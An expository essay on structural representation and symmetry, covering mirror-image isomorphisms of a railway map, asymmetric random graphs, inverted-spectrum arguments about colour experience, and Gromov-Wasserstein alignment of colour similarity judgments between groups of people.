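# When a representation's structure fits its target and the target's mirror image equally well

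## What a matching structure leaves open

A structural representation is one whose parts stand in relations that match the relations among the things it represents. Those things, with their relations, are the representation's target. The dots on a road map look nothing like towns, but the distances between the dots, multiplied by the scale, give the distances between the towns, so a driver can find how far apart two towns are by measuring the map. Philosophers and psychologists have extended the idea to scientific models, mental images and whatever in a rat's brain guides it home.

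A representation's structure can match its target perfectly and still leave open what it represents. Some targets are symmetric in that swapping left and right, or red and green in an old argument about colour experience, leaves all their relations unchanged. A structure that matches such a target matches the target's mirror image equally well, so something other than the match must determine which of the two it represents, if anything does.

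Suppose a railway line has four stations: Ashby at 0 km, Barton at 2, Corley at 5 and Denham at 7. A strip of card has four unnamed dots at 0, 2, 5 and 7 cm. The card fits the line with its left-hand dot on Ashby. It fits equally well with that dot on Denham, because the gaps between stations are 2, 3 and 2 km in either direction. All six distances between stations match both ways, including those that skip a station. For example, Ashby to Corley is 5 km, and so is Denham to Barton.

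An isomorphism pairs the elements of two structures one-to-one, so that each relation being considered holds among elements of the first exactly when the corresponding relation holds among their partners in the second. There are two isomorphisms from the card to the line. An automorphism, or symmetry, is an isomorphism from a structure to itself. Every structure has a trivial automorphism, which leaves each element in place, and any other automorphism is nontrivial. The line's only nontrivial automorphism is the reversal. (Ashby and Denham are the only stations 7 km apart, so an automorphism must either keep both in place or exchange them, and either option determines where the inner stations go.) The orbit of an element is the set of elements to which the automorphisms can carry it. The line has two orbits, one containing the two termini and the other the two inner stations.

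If Denham is moved out to 9 km, the gaps become 2, 3 and 4, and the six distances are 2, 3, 4, 5, 7 and 9. These are all different, so the line is rigid, meaning its only automorphism is the one that moves nothing. A card with dots at 0, 2, 5 and 9 cm fits it in exactly one way. When a card fits a line, the number of fits always equals the number of symmetries of the line, because following one isomorphism from card to line with each symmetry gives every such isomorphism exactly once.

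The words "every relation in question" carry a lot of weight. As Isaac (2019), in *The Allegory of Isomorphism*, points out, it makes no sense to ask whether two structures are isomorphic until someone has stipulated which relations the pairing must preserve. The whole numbers and the fractions match if only their quantity counts, and fail to match once their order counts too, since there is always another fraction between any two. The same goes for symmetries. Here is how many automorphisms the two railway lines have under different stipulations, counting the one that moves nothing:

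| Relations to preserve | Stations at 0, 2, 5, 7 km | Stations at 0, 2, 5, 9 km |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None, just four stations | 24 | 24 |
| Which station lies between which | 2 | 2 |
| Distances | 2 | 1 |
| Distances, with Ashby marked | 1 | 1 |

### What the ambiguity damages

In 1991 the philosopher Chris Swoyer gave a general account of structural representation. He held that a representation shares a structure with the thing it depicts, so people can reason directly about the representation and draw conclusions about the thing. Swoyer called this surrogative reasoning, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* makes it a condition on any acceptable theory of how scientific models represent. The psychologist Kenneth Craik had suggested something similar about minds in 1943, that an organism with a small-scale model of reality in its head could try out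 its options there before acting on them.

Surrogative reasoning with the railway card works at first. The card shows that no two stations are 4 km apart, that the end gaps are equal, and that each terminus is 5 km from the farther of the two inner stations, all of which is true of the line on both readings. But if someone pencils a cross on the second dot to show where a friend lives, the friend lives at Barton on one reading and at Corley on the other, and a visitor who goes to the wrong station has a 3 km walk.

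So a symmetry undermines conclusions about which element is which but not conclusions about the relations, and its effect depends on how someone uses the representation. Artiga (2026), in *Understanding Structural Representations*, defines a structural representation as a mechanism that uses a structural correspondence between vehicles (the items that do the representing, such as dots or patterns of neural firing) and a target domain to accomplish some task, so an unused correspondence doesn't qualify. Artiga also separates the use of individual vehicles from the use of the relations between them. A traveller from Paris to Berlin needs both, since she has to know which dots are Paris and Berlin as well as how far apart they lie. The reversed railway card preserves the distances but doesn't let her identify the cities.

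### Matching the wrong thing, and matching the right thing twice

A much better-known complaint about structural representation is that a structure can also fit the wrong domain. This is easily confused with the mirror-image problem. Four siblings aged 30, 32, 35 and 39 have the same structure as the rigid line whose stations are at 0, 2, 5 and 9 km, with years in place of kilometres. The card matches the railway in only one way and the siblings in only one way, so rigidity doesn't prevent a match with the wrong domain. Morgan (2013), in *Representations gone mental*, gives the example of a New York subway map whose pattern of connections might also be that of some population of neurons in the reader's brain, though nobody thinks the map is about the neurons.

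In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman made an extreme version of this complaint. Bertrand Russell had claimed that perception tells us only the structure of the external world. Newman replied that any collection of things has any structure we like, provided there are enough of them. For example, we can pair four apples with the four stations and define the "distance" between two apples as the distance between their paired stations. The apples then match the railway. Isaac, who discusses Newman's argument together with later ones by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, thinks it goes wrong by inventing relations to suit the match. A claim of isomorphism is meaningful only if it concerns relations that were already there. A claim of representation also needs some reason to expect the match, such as a mechanism that produces it in the way a lens produces an image.

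That seems a good reply to the apples, but it does not help with the railway card. Distance along the track is a legitimate relation that nobody made up to get a match, and a surveyor may well have produced the card by measuring the line. Yet both readings of the card preserve every distance. The problem here is that a representation can match its own target in more than one way. This is separate from the problem that isomorphisms are too easy to find, and answers to that problem do not automatically carry over.

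Johnson (2002) distinguishes the two in *Structural Semantics*, a dissertation on mental representation. To illustrate how a structure can match its target in more than one way, Johnson uses the Autobot, a mechanical car invented by the philosopher Robert Cummins. Cog wheels on the rear axle pull a card through the car as it rolls, and a pin follows a jagged slit in the card and steers the car. If the bends in the slit correspond to the turns of a maze, the car gets through. If the card is inserted upside down, every bend that steered left steers right. Following Cummins, Johnson counts two isomorphisms between the slit and the maze, one that pairs left with left and one that pairs left with right.

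Whether this count is correct again depends on the list of relations. If the list contains only the lengths between turns and whether two turns go the same way, both pairings preserve it. If "turns left" is also on the list, the second pairing fits a different maze, the mirror image of the one the car is in. The example could therefore illustrate either difficulty, depending on the list. The reversed railway is a clearer case because the target and its mirrored version are the same four stations.

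Cummins did not think this mattered much. As Johnson reports his view, representational content is never unique, and a badly oriented map still contains the correct information. On this view, a system succeeds because its target is among the things the card matches. Johnson objects that we cannot check whether the content agrees with the target unless we can first say what the content is.

### Why more relations mean fewer symmetries

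An automorphism has to preserve every relation on the list. Add a relation, and each rearrangement of the elements faces one more condition. A rearrangement that broke a relation before still breaks it, and one that used to pass may now fail. So the set of automorphisms can shrink when relations come in, and it can never grow. Philosophers of physics have made this a way of measuring how much structure a theory attributes to the world, and Barrett, Manchak and Weatherall (2023), in *On Automorphism Criteria for Comparing Amounts of Mathematical Structure*, trace the slogan to John Earman, who wrote in 1989 that symmetries become narrower as structure becomes richer. Their simplest example is the set of natural numbers with no relations at all, where any number can trade places with any other. Mark the number 0, and every rearrangement that moves 0 drops out. (The remaining numbers are still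 interchangeable, so one mark on its own does not make this structure rigid.)

Adding a relation can remove symmetries, but it doesn't have to. In the table above, adding distances to the 0, 2, 5, 7 line removed no symmetry that betweenness had left. By a proposition that Barrett and colleagues prove, an added relation leaves the symmetries unchanged exactly when all of them already preserve it. On the railway, marking both termini changes nothing, and neither does putting a bench at both inner stations, but a bench at Barton alone removes the reversal. An addition removes a symmetry only if it treats two members of the same orbit differently. Barrett and colleagues also conclude that counting automorphisms can't be the full measure of structure. The railway supports this, since a line with its distances has more structure than a line with only the order of its stations, although both have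 the same two symmetries.

The extra relation also has to appear on the card. Denham may have a cathedral and Ashby a bus shelter, but a card that shows only distances still fits the line both ways. A lopsided card can also fit a symmetric line both ways. For example, a card that omits one station, with dots at 0, 5 and 7 cm, is rigid, since its distances are 5, 2 and 7. It still fits the line twice, once on Ashby, Corley and Denham and once on Denham, Barton and Ashby. Many authors, Johnson among them, replace isomorphism with homomorphism, a looser structure-preserving map that need not be one-to-one or reach every element of the target. This allows for representations that leave things out, but it does not get rid of mirrored readings.

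Symmetric targets are very rare among finite structures picked at random. The classic result is about graphs, which are sets of points (vertices) with lines (edges) joining some of the pairs. In 1963 Erdös and Rényi proved in *Asymmetric Graphs* that almost all finite graphs are asymmetric, their word for rigid. If every graph on *n* labelled vertices is equally likely to be chosen, the chance of choosing one with a nontrivial automorphism goes to zero as *n* grows.

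The simplest kind of symmetry, an exchange of two vertices, illustrates why. The exchange is an automorphism only if every other vertex is connected to both or to neither, which has probability one half for each of those vertices in a random graph. With 30 vertices, the other 28 must all meet this condition, so the chance for a given pair is about one in 268 million. There are 435 pairs, so the chance that any exchange works is less than two in a million. Rearrangements that move more vertices are far more numerous, but they also impose more conditions, and most of the proof goes into showing that the extra conditions outweigh the larger number of rearrangements. Ambrosimov (1992), in *An asymptotic formula for the number of asymmetric graphs*, later estimated how fast the proportion of symmetric graphs shrinks as the number of vertices grows.

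The theorem also shows how far most large graphs are from being symmetric. Erdős and Rényi measured a graph's asymmetry by the smallest number of edges one must add or delete to make it symmetric. This number is at most (*n* − 1)/2 for a graph with *n* vertices, and for most large graphs it is close to *n*/2, so a typical large graph is about as asymmetric as a graph can be. But *n*/2 is a small share of all the pairs of vertices. With 30 vertices, 14 well-chosen changes among the 435 possible edges are always enough to produce a symmetry, though it may only exchange two vertices. A representation that gets a few per cent of the relations wrong could therefore, with bad luck, fail to distinguish two elements that an exact one would distinguish.

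The result has limits, some of which Erdös and Rényi found themselves. All graphs with two to five vertices are symmetric, and asymmetric ones first appear at six. Almost all large trees (connected graphs without loops) are also symmetric, because they nearly always contain two end vertices attached to the same vertex, and these can be swapped. A random graph with infinitely many vertices is symmetric with probability 1, since any finite pattern of connections recurs infinitely often and one can always find a match for the next vertex. The theorem is also about graphs chosen at random, and rooms, clock faces and number systems are not chosen that way. People who build or study them often want regularity, so the theorem gives little reason to expect that a particular target will be rigid. It does suggest that a symmetry, where there is one, usually has an explanation.

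### Four answers

What should one say about the railway card with the pencilled cross? There are four candidate answers, and they can be combined.

One can look for richer relations. If Ashby is at sea level and Denham at 300 m, a card that also shows heights fits in only one way, and the cross is on Barton. Johnson expects something like this to happen as a cognitive system learns more, because the original target turns out to be part of a larger structure. This works only if the target has some relation that mirroring would change.

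One response is to appeal to an anchor, a fact outside the matching relations, such as a causal link, a label or a pointing gesture, that ties an element of the representation to one element of the target. If the left-hand dot is labelled "Ashby", each of the other three dots can match only one station. "Defending the Structural Concept of Representation" (Bartels 2006) gives a general version of this answer, in which homomorphism settles only what a structure could represent, and intentional or causal mechanisms determine what it does represent. For brains, which have no mapmaker to supply intentions, Morgan discusses two sources of anchoring. The environment may causally shape the inner map, and the map may guide what the animal does. Nicholas Shea's requirement that the animal exploit the match is a similar proposal. Most of these proposals were made with the subway map and the neurons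 in mind, and an anchor that deals with that case may be too coarse for this one. Knowing that the card came from this railway rules out the four siblings but doesn't settle which end is which, so the anchor has to pick out an individual station.

One can say that a single reading is intended but nobody can find out which. Perhaps the surveyor began at Ashby, put her first dot on the left, marked her friend's house and died without telling anyone. Then the cross stands for Barton, but anyone who finds the card can only guess.

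Alternatively, the card may never have had more content than the two readings share. Suppose a clerk receives six distances, 2, 2, 3, 5, 5 and 7 km, without station names. He works out that four dots on a line with those distances must lie at 0, 2, 5 and 7, and draws them. Nothing he did or thought connects the left-hand dot with Ashby rather than Denham. If he adds a cross to the second dot, it can mean at most "one of the inner stations". No fact settles which one, so the content is indeterminate on that point. Johnson makes a similar argument about minds, that if a system cannot represent the difference between two mappings, there is no difference relative to that system.

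The surveyor's card and the clerk's card could be identical. Someone who thinks content depends only on a representation's structure must then give the same verdict on both. But someone who lets a card's history count can say that the finder of the surveyor's card is ignorant of something and the finder of the clerk's card is not.

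## Inverted colours: which swaps would go unnoticed

A person's colour experiences might fit the colours of things in more than one way. In 1690 John Locke imagined two men, one of whom gets from a violet the experience that the other gets from a marigold, and vice versa. Both learned their colour words from the people around them, so both call violets "blue" and marigolds "yellow", and both can sort flowers equally well. Locke thought nobody could ever discover the difference, because one man's mind cannot pass into another man's body to see how things look from there.

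In the standard modern version of the inverted spectrum, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia*, strawberries and ripe tomatoes look to one person the way grass and cucumbers look to others. Philosophers call these felt qualities of experience qualia. Some swaps would be much easier to detect than others. In *Consciousness and Isomorphism*, the vision scientist Stephen Palmer identifies them by checking whether each swap is a symmetry of the relations among colours. If a swap preserves every relation that people can report, someone with swapped colours gives the same answers as everyone else.

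### Reversing the rainbow

People with normal colour vision agree that red is more like orange than like green. A researcher can use enough such judgments to build a colour space, a map on which each point is a colour experience and nearby points are similar experiences. The simplest is Newton's colour circle, which runs from red through orange, yellow, chartreuse (yellow-green), green, cyan (blue-green), blue and purple back to red.

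Palmer first takes the inverted spectrum literally, as a rainbow seen upside down. On the colour circle, this is a reflection about the diameter that passes through 550-nanometre light, roughly the middle of the visible range. It swaps red with purple, orange with blue, yellow with cyan, and green with chartreuse. A rainbow-reversed woman will still say that red is more like orange than like green, because she experiences red as purple, orange as blue, and green as chartreuse, and purple is closer to blue than to chartreuse.

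Her similarity judgments also all come out right, because a reflection preserves every distance on the circle. Every other reflection across a line through the centre does the same, as does every rotation. Some rotation carries any hue to any other, so all the hues are in a single orbit. If we could measure only similarity on the plain circle, Locke would be right that a swap could go undetected, and there would be infinitely many such swaps.

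But people also agree about which colours look like mixtures. Orange looks as though it contains red and yellow, and purple as though it contains red and blue. One shade of red has no trace of yellow or blue, and nobody describes it as a mixture of orange and purple, although it lies between them on the circle. Colour scientists call such shades unique hues, and there are four: red, yellow, green and blue. The purple sample gives the rainbow-reversed woman the experience of pure red, so her swap would be noticed when she called purple a pure colour and red a mixture. She would also pick out orange, cyan and chartreuse as pure.

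To pass this test, a swap has to send unique hues to unique hues. Red can go to any of the four positions. Green is opposite red on the circle, so it must end up opposite red's new position. Yellow can take either of the two positions left, and blue gets the other. That gives eight transformations, which Palmer lists as four reflections and four rotations. One rotation is a full turn, which changes nothing, so seven swaps would still go unnoticed.

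### Adding lightness

Colours also differ in lightness and in saturation (how vivid they are), so the full colour space has three dimensions. Palmer draws it as a spindle with white at the top and black at the bottom, lopsided because saturated yellow is much lighter than saturated blue. If a woman sees yellow things as blue and blue things as yellow, she will say that a lemon is darker than a blueberry, and everyone will notice. Her swap could go unnoticed only if black and white were swapped as well.

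On Palmer's approximate picture, yellow is the lightest of the four pure hues, blue is the darkest, and red and green are somewhere in the middle. A swap therefore can't exchange red or green with yellow or blue, because that would move a middling hue to one of the extremes. This removes four of the eight transformations:

| How red, yellow, green and blue things look | Preserved once lightness counts? |
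| --- | --- |
| Red, yellow, green, blue (no change) | Yes |
| Green, yellow, red, blue | Yes, approximately |
| Red, blue, green, yellow | Only if black and white are swapped too |
| Green, blue, red, yellow | Only if black and white are swapped too |
| Yellow, green, blue, red | No |
| Blue, red, yellow, green | No |
| Yellow, red, blue, green | No |
| Blue, green, yellow, red | No |

Three colour reversals would go unnoticed. One swaps only red and green, another swaps blue with yellow and black with white, and the last swaps all three pairs. Palmer considers the red-green reversal the simplest and by far the most plausible. Locke's example of violet and marigold is less plausible because it swaps blue and yellow, so one of his two men would also have to see snow the way the other sees coal.

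### What colour words add

In 1969, Brent Berlin and Paul Kay published a study of basic colour terms across languages, meaning common single words that refer mainly to colours rather than to objects or substances. English has eleven: red, green, blue, yellow, black, white, grey, orange, purple, brown and pink. Kay and Chad McDaniel later analysed the terms other than the six primaries as combinations of primaries. Orange, for example, covers colours that are both reddish and yellowish.

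Many possible combinations have no basic term. There is a word for light red (pink) but none for light green, and there are words for red-yellow and red-blue mixtures but none for green-yellow or green-blue ones. (Chartreuse and cyan are too rare to count.) If these gaps reflect something uneven in colour experience itself, they should expose an inverted person. Palmer works through the red-green case and reports that the other two reversals fail in a similar way. Here is how the six mixed terms on Kay and McDaniel's list fare under each reversal. It includes *goluboi*, the Russian word for light blue:

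| Term | Red-green reversed | Blue-yellow and black-white reversed | All three reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Orange (red and yellow) | Yellow-green, no term | Purple | Blue-green, no term |
| Purple (red and blue) | Blue-green, no term | Orange | Yellow-green, no term |
| Pink (white and red) | Light green, no term | Dark red, no term | Dark green, no term |
| Brown (black and yellow) | Brown | *Goluboi* | *Goluboi* |
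| *Goluboi* (white and blue) | *Goluboi* | Brown | Brown |
| Grey (black and white) | Grey | Grey | Grey |

Every reversal has at least one gap, so there is no symmetry if the terms are taken at face value. But some reversals have more gaps than others, and pink is the only obstacle to the middle one, which Palmer finds much less plausible than the red-green one. Some languages with fewer colour words have one term for warm colours (red or yellow) and another for cool ones (green or blue). Reversing all three pairs exchanges these two terms, while the other two reversals turn both into groupings that no term covers.

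It is also unclear how to use the gaps as a test. A red-green reversed man learned "orange" and "purple" as a child like everyone else, so he will use the words correctly. At most, he might find it odd that a language has these words and none for blue-green. Palmer is not convinced that this would show up in behaviour, since a lifetime of using the usual categories might make them seem natural. The test of unique hues is much better, because the person points at a colour sample and either picks the usual one or does not.

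### How lopsided colour space is

The three remaining symmetries are only approximate, and how much that matters depends on measurement. The philosopher C. L. Hardin has argued that colour space is so irregular that any inversion would be detectable. People can distinguish more shades between red and blue than between green and yellow. Yellow turns brown when darkened, whereas dark blue still looks blue. A pale bluish red is pink, which looks like a different colour from a saturated bluish red, whereas a pale greenish yellow looks much like a saturated one. Red also seems warm and blue seems cool, perhaps for reasons other than learned associations with fire and water.

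According to *Explaining Colour Phenomenology*, Hardin, Austen Clark and others hold that asymmetries like these belong to the appearances themselves and also have physiological explanations. But not all of them bear on the red-green reversal. That reversal maps the red-blue range onto the green-blue range, while swapping both hue pairs maps red-blue onto green-yellow. So the comparison of red-blue with green-yellow, taken alone, counts against the double swap but not the red-green one. The same goes for the pale colours. The brown example compares dark yellow with dark blue, so it would reveal a blue-yellow swap, which differences in lightness would already reveal. Warmth does bear on the red-green reversal, since people usually count red as warm and green as cool. But if the feeling of warmth comes from fires and sunsets, a reversed person would learn it from them too.

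MacLaury (1999), in *Asymmetry among Hering primaries thwarts the Inverted spectrum argument*, makes a more direct objection. The Hering primaries are the four unique hues plus black and white, named after the physiologist Ewald Hering. MacLaury argues that their purest examples, including those of red and green, differ in lightness. Someone with reversed colours should therefore choose chips of the wrong lightness when asked to pick the best red and the best green from a standard colour chart. This is a much better test than asking whether "orange" is an odd word to have. Psychologists can also test the whole symmetry by checking whether two people's similarity judgments line up correctly when nobody uses the colour names.

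### People who may really be reversed

All the reversed people up to this point have been imaginary. Nida-Rümelin (1996), in *Pseudonormal Vision*, argues that some may exist. The retina has three types of colour-sensitive cell, or cone, which she labels R, G and B. Each type normally contains its own light-absorbing pigment. The visual system compares their average levels of stimulation *r*, *g* and *b* and sends the results to the brain along two channels. In the simple model that she takes from the vision scientist Robert Boynton, the channels compute

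red-green = *r* − *g*

yellow-blue = *r* + *g* − *b*

A positive value in the red-green channel goes with seeing something as reddish, a negative value with seeing it as greenish, and zero with seeing it as neither. The yellow-blue channel works the same way for yellow and blue.

On the prevailing theory, people with red-green colour blindness have the same pigment in their R-cones and G-cones. So *r* always equals *g*, the red-green channel stays at zero, and nothing looks red or green. In one form of the condition the R-cones contain the G-pigment, and in the other the G-cones contain the R-pigment. A different gene causes each form. According to the model of inheritance that Nida-Rümelin relies on, both genes can be active in one person, whose two pigments are then swapped.

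Suppose a tomato stimulates an ordinary eye at *r* = 8, *g* = 3 and *b* = 1. The channels read 5 and 10, a reddish colour with some yellow in it. In an eye with exchanged pigments, the same tomato gives *r* = 3 and *g* = 8, so the channels read −5 and 10. The yellow is unchanged because *r* + *g* is the same, but the red has become an equal amount of green. Vision scientists call people with exchanged pigments pseudonormal, since they would appear to have normal colour vision. Nida-Rümelin cites a 1974 estimate that 14 in every 10,000 males are pseudonormal. Boynton thought the reversal would be difficult or impossible to prove.

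Nobody has identified a pseudonormal person. Palmer says that such people should exist and that, if they do, the failure to find one suggests the reversal is very hard to detect. The failure is also what we would expect if there were no pseudonormal people. The 1974 estimate comes from a model of inheritance that geneticists proposed before anyone had isolated the pigment genes.

The argument also depends on the connections behind the cones staying the same when the pigments are exchanged. If the developing visual system instead connects each cone according to how it responds to light, a cone with the exchanged pigment would get the connections that suit its new pigment. The red-green channel would then have its usual sign, and the tomato would look red.

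Whether a pseudonormal man's choices on MacLaury's chart would reveal his condition depends on where the asymmetry between red and green comes from. If it comes entirely from how surfaces reflect light and how the cone pigments absorb it, every chip drives his red-green channel to exactly the negative of the usual value. The chip that looks most strongly red to others then looks most strongly green to him, and he picks it as the best "red" like everyone else. He would go unnoticed even if the best red and the best green were at very different lightnesses.

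But if some of the lopsidedness arises in the channel or further along in the brain, he will fail somewhere. Nida-Rümelin similarly says that if red and green sensations have different innate effects on emotion or on other kinds of perception, and learning doesn't override them, careful experiments could find pseudonormal people. Otherwise, only an examination of the retina could.

### An objection to functionalism

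Philosophers care about undetectable inversion partly because it bears on functionalism, the view that a mental state's causal role makes it the kind of state it is. That role consists of what typically causes the state and how the state affects behaviour and other mental states. If two people's states could have exactly the same roles while their experiences differed, functionalism would be false. The most direct defence is to deny that such a pair could exist. Hardin accepts that experiences could be inverted but thinks the irregularities of colour space would always make the difference detectable, which helps the functionalist.

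Nida-Rümelin thinks pseudonormal vision is a problem for functionalists even if no pseudonormal person exists. She holds that a philosophical theory should not imply that a hypothesis is incoherent or false when colour scientists take it seriously. Experiments should settle whether red and green sensations have different innate effects. But some functionalists claim that "seeing red" means being in a state with a certain causal role. On that view, a complete reversal with identical causal roles is incoherent, so the experiments could have only one result. She calls this a serious objection rather than a refutation, since a philosopher might have good enough reasons to override the scientists' description.

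Ross (1999), in *Color Science and Spectrum Inversion*, replies that the colour scientists' description makes a philosophical assumption. The change in the channel's sign implies that the tomato looks green only on the assumption that the brain's internal state determines what colour a person experiences. Ross calls this assumption phenomenal internalism. He contrasts it with phenomenal externalism, on which the experienced colour depends on how the internal state is related to the physical properties of objects. On this view, red is a property of the tomato. Most people's brains encode it with a positive value and pseudonormal people's brains encode it with a negative one, but both groups see red, so the pseudonormal code is unusual but the colour experience is not inverted.

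Externalists hold that the internal structure fits the colours of things in two ways, and that a connection to the outside world picks out one of them. Nida-Rümelin finds this mysterious, because the same brain state would be an experience of red in one person and of green in another, and the brain has no access to the difference in what caused it. Ross replies that this objection merely restates internalism. Ross adds in a further reply that externalists accept the opponent channels and the rest of colour science, and deny only that the felt quality of redness is an internal property.

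Ross seems right that the science alone doesn't settle this. A change within one person is a harder case for him. Palmer imagines a drug called invertacillin that quickly exchanges the pigments in two types of cone without affecting memory or the use of colour words. Someone who took it would presumably report that blood now looks green and grass looks red. Nida-Rümelin makes the same prediction for an adult whose cones begin to produce the wrong pigments, though she uses it against a different view, that cone types should be defined by the light they respond to. The drug doesn't change a tomato's physical properties, so an externalist needs to explain why the tomato looks different afterwards.

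One possible explanation is that a person's history fixes the code, so a state that has always stood for green still stands for green the day after the drug. On that view, the man who took the drug sees the tomato wrongly, while a man born with the same retina sees it correctly. The surveyor's card and the clerk's card also differed only in their histories. This explanation keeps the external anchor, but it implies that two people with matching brains could have opposite colour experiences, which internalists will find very hard to believe.

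More modestly, Palmer's drug would also show that a person's red-green dimension had been reversed, but it would not show anyone else how blood looked to that person before or after.

### Whether symmetry matters at all

The asymmetry of human colour space may also fail to defend functionalism. Cohen (1999), in *Why asymmetries in color space cannot save functionalism*, objects that the asymmetry results from the contingent makeup of human visual systems, whereas functionalism is usually a claim about what it is to see red for any creature that sees it. If some possible creature had a perfectly symmetrical colour space, two such creatures could apparently be inverted relative to each other with no difference in the roles of their states. The fact that human yellow is lighter than human blue doesn't rule this out. A functionalist can avoid the objection by making a claim only about humans,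 but that theory is much narrower.

Cohen also objects that Palmer's constraints fail to rule out many nontrivial transformations, several of which appear in Palmer's own chapter. Palmer's analysis of symmetries assumes that both people have the same set of colour experiences and differ only in which objects produce which. Without that assumption, your experiences might all be more vivid than mine, yet we could still tell apart the same number of shades if I were more sensitive to small differences in my experience. My colour experiences could also be of a kind that you never have, or I could process information about wavelengths without having any colour experiences.

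These possibilities lead Palmer to conjecture that behaviour can reveal only the relations among a person's experiences, a limit he calls the isomorphism constraint. If he is right, anything with the same relations would produce the same behaviour, whether or not the colour space has symmetries.

Donald Hoffman goes further and argues that behaviour doesn't even fix the relations among colour experiences. *The scrambling theorem* (2006) offers a proof that any one-to-one reshuffling of colour experiences is logically possible without a functional difference, whatever the symmetries of colour space. *Consciousness and the Interface Theory of Perception* illustrates this with Jack and Jill, who have two colour experiences each and see only tomatoes and limes. When they see a tomato, Jack has the red experience and Jill has the green one, but both say "red". Hoffman claims that the same holds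 for any number of experiences and any scrambling, and that no experiment could tell the two people apart, even with brain imaging and neural recording.

Let *f* take each object to the experience it produces in Jack, and let *g* take each of his experiences to what he says. An observer sees only the combination, *g*(*f*(object)). Now let *s* be any reshuffling of the experiences. Suppose each object produces the experience *s*(*f*(object)) in Jill, and she undoes the reshuffling before she speaks. The two steps cancel, so she says exactly what Jack says. Her similarity judgments can also match his if she undoes the reshuffling before every comparison.

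That last step has a strange consequence. Suppose red, orange and green samples give Jill the experiences that blue, yellow and purple ones, respectively, give Jack. She says, as everyone does, that the red sample is more like the orange one than the green one. But Jack's blue experience is more like his purple one than his yellow one. So either Jill is wrong about her own experiences, or the similarity of two experiences is just a person's disposition to judge them similar.

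Hoffman's scrambling argument resembles Newman's, which invents relations to make the structures match. If experiences have real similarities that people notice and report, as Palmer assumes, then an arbitrary scrambling would change those similarities, and only a symmetry would go unnoticed. If they don't, any scrambling could go unnoticed, as Hoffman claims.

Hoffman concludes that experiences cannot be identical to functional relations, though functional relations might still cause them. The argument's weakness is that it assumes experiences can be rearranged while every function stays fixed, which a functionalist who identifies experiences with functions denies. Hoffman prefers a formal argument because he considers arguments about what people can imagine fruitless. But the disagreement about whether inversion is conceivable then becomes a disagreement about whether the formalism describes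 anything.

A functionalist can instead accept that relations are all there is to colour. Jacob Berger defended a view along these lines in 2021, called quality-space functionalism, which identifies a colour by its place in a space of similarities and differences. If that space is rigid, each colour has a place that no other colour could occupy, so inversion is impossible. If the space has an exact red-green symmetry, red and green occupy equivalent places. On this view, two people related by that symmetry would not differ at all, although each would still see red and green as different colours.

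## Matching colours between people and language models without labels

If every colour has a place in colour space that no other colour could occupy, it should be possible to match one person's colours with another's without knowing which is which. An experimenter would record how different each person finds each pair of colours, remove the colour names, and look for the matching between the two people's colours that makes their lists agree. Researchers at the University of Tokyo and Monash University have tried this on groups of people and on language models.

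### Matching by distances alone

Each side supplies a similarity matrix, here a table of numerical differences between every pair of items. Neuroscientists usually compare two such tables by correlating them entry by entry, matching red-green with red-green, for example. This method, representational similarity analysis, assumes that your red corresponds to my red, so it cannot show that your red corresponds to my green.

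Gromov-Wasserstein alignment drops the assumption. Let *D*(*i*, *j*) be the difference between items *i* and *j* in one table and *D′* the same for the other table. A pairing π sends each item *i* of the first table to an item π(*i*) of the second, and its cost is

the sum, over all pairs of items *i* and *j*, of (*D*(*i*, *j*) − *D′*(π(*i*), π(*j*)))²

The best pairing has the smallest sum of squared differences between corresponding distances. For the railway with stations at 0, 2, 5 and 7 km and the card with dots at 0, 2, 5 and 7 cm, pairing them in order gives a sum of 0. Exchanging only the two inner dots gives 36, because four of the six distances are then wrong by 3. Reversing the whole card gives 0 again.

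This holds for any symmetric structure. Xu and Kanan (2026) prove it briefly in *More Data Cannot Break a Symmetry*. Applying a symmetry before the pairing only reorders the terms of the sum, so the total stays the same. The best pairings therefore come in sets, as the card's two fits did, and no amount of computing can choose among them. This was already known, but Xu and Kanan tested its practical effect on nine hues spaced evenly around a circle, an arrangement with 18 symmetries (nine rotations, counting the one that moves nothing, and nine reflections). In 300 repetitions, every match the search returned was one of the 18, with zero mismatch. Giving the search 64 times as many starting points hardly helped. With the same amount of noise, the search matched nine irregularly placed points correctly every time.

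Adding more hues around the same circle doesn't help the matching either, but varying the colours' lightness and vividness does. Xu and Kanan showed this with 93 sets of internal activity from twelve vision networks. They split the units of each set into halves and aligned one half's similarity matrix with the other's, so the correct match for every colour was itself. With the nine evenly spaced hues, 75% of the matches went badly wrong, compared with 2% for nine colours chosen to avoid near-symmetries.

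Larger sets have too many possible pairings to try them all. For 93 colours, there are more than 10¹⁴⁴. The algorithm starts from a random plan that may split each colour among several partners, and adjusts the plan until small changes no longer lower the cost. It does this hundreds of times, and the researchers keep the lowest-cost plan. They put the labels back only after choosing this plan, and then calculate the matching rate, which is the proportion of colours whose strongest partner is the same colour.

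Suppose Jill sees yellow things as blue and blue things as yellow, but sees black and white normally. Her table of colour differences will not be the same as Jack's. The pairing with the least mismatch will put her lemon with his blueberry, because those two give the same experience, and checking the labels will reveal the swap. A correlation between the tables could show only that they differ.

But if Jill's swap is an exact symmetry of colour space, her table is identical to Jack's, so the method pairs her tomato with his tomato and she gets a perfect score. If the samples are evenly balanced between reds and greens, pairing tomato with cucumber will score equally well, which hints at the problem. If there are more reds than greens, there is no tie. A high matching rate is therefore evidence against swaps that would change the similarities, but it is not evidence for or against an exact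 version of any of Palmer's three symmetries.

### Ninety-three colours

Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is my "red" your "red"?*, collected judgments online from 426 people with typical colour vision ("colour-neurotypical") and 257 who described themselves as colour-blind. The researchers checked these self-reports with plates on which a number is hidden among coloured dots, and think that most of the colour-blind participants have some form of red-green colour blindness. Participants saw two coloured discs for a quarter of a second and rated how different they were on an eight-point scale.

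The 93 colours form 4,371 pairs, counting each colour paired with itself, and nobody judged more than 162 of them, so the researchers pooled ratings across people. They drew two separate groups of 128 people at random and took 75 ratings from each person. For each group, they estimated the colour positions that best fitted the ratings, then aligned the two groups' sets of distances between colours. They repeated this with 20 random draws for each kind of comparison. The matching rates below are averages over those draws, and the correlations come from one example draw.

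| Groups compared | Correlation | Right colour is best match | Right colour in top three | Right colour in top five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neurotypical with neurotypical | 0.88 | 51% | 83% | 94% |
| Colour-blind with colour-blind | 0.91 | 57% | 87% | 95% |
| Neurotypical with colour-blind | 0.66 | 3.8% | 8.3% | 11.7% |
| Chance | | 1.1% | 3.2% | 5.4% |

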